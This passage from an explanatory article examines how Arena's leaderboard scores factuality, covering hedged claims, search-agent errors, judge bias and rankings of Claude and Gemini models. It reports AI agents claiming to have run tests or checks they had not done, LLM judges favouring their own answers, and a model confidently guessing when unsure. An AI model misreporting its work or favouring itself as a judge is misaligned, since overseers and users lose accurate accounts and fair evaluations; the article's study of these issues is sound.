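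Arena hasn't explained how it treats hedged claims. If "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure" counts the same as "It was 1912", the fact check penalizes a wrong date equally whether or not the model expresses doubt. The ranking would then reward models for leaving out uncertain claims, but not for stating their uncertainty accurately.

The search agents can also be wrong. Random mistakes matter little over thousands of battles, although they make models look more alike than they are. Consistent mistakes matter more, and they may occur when a claim is true but the agents can't find support for it because it concerns a recent event or appears only in a printed book. The method for extracting claims also affects the score. Yixiao Song's doctoral research, summarised in UMass CICS's *PhD Thesis Defense*, produced VeriScore, which also extracts claims and checks them against the web. Human annotators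 preferred it to the older systems FActScore and SAFE in 93% of cases.

The ranking may also be biased towards particular developers. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. Checking a claim against web pages depends less on taste than choosing the better answer, so the bias may be much smaller here. But in its account of the method, Arena doesn't identify the models behind the search agents or give their error rate, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer benefits.

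The ranking misses some hallucinations because they can't be checked against web pages, such as when a model falsely reports that it ran a set of tests and they all passed. Arena covers some of these cases in its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026. The index compares 27 models on 90,000 sessions of real work by AI agents. Even leading models sometimes claimed to have done checks they had not done.

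### The leaders with and without fact checks

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first in Text Arena with factuality switched on, according to Daily News' *Claude Opus 5 with Max Reasoning Tops LMSYS Arena Leaderboards*, an automated news summary. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists the model as joining on 27 July. By early September, it was outside the top three on votes alone. The top three in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on Arena, were Claude Fable 5 with 1507 points, Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 1504. The fact checks may have helped Opus 5, but new models had joined in the meantime, and gaps this small can be due to chance.

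Opus 5 ranked first despite evidence that it doesn't always admit doubt. The Decoder reported that on AA-Omniscience, the model answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A model can rank high on Arena's combined list if people like its answers and most of its claims are true, even if it guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

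Google's models had taken the lead in Arena's votes by late November 2026, when IT之家 listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. These two models also have the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. A model can therefore lead the vote even if it often abstains on obscure questions, although Arena's visitors may rarely see it do so.
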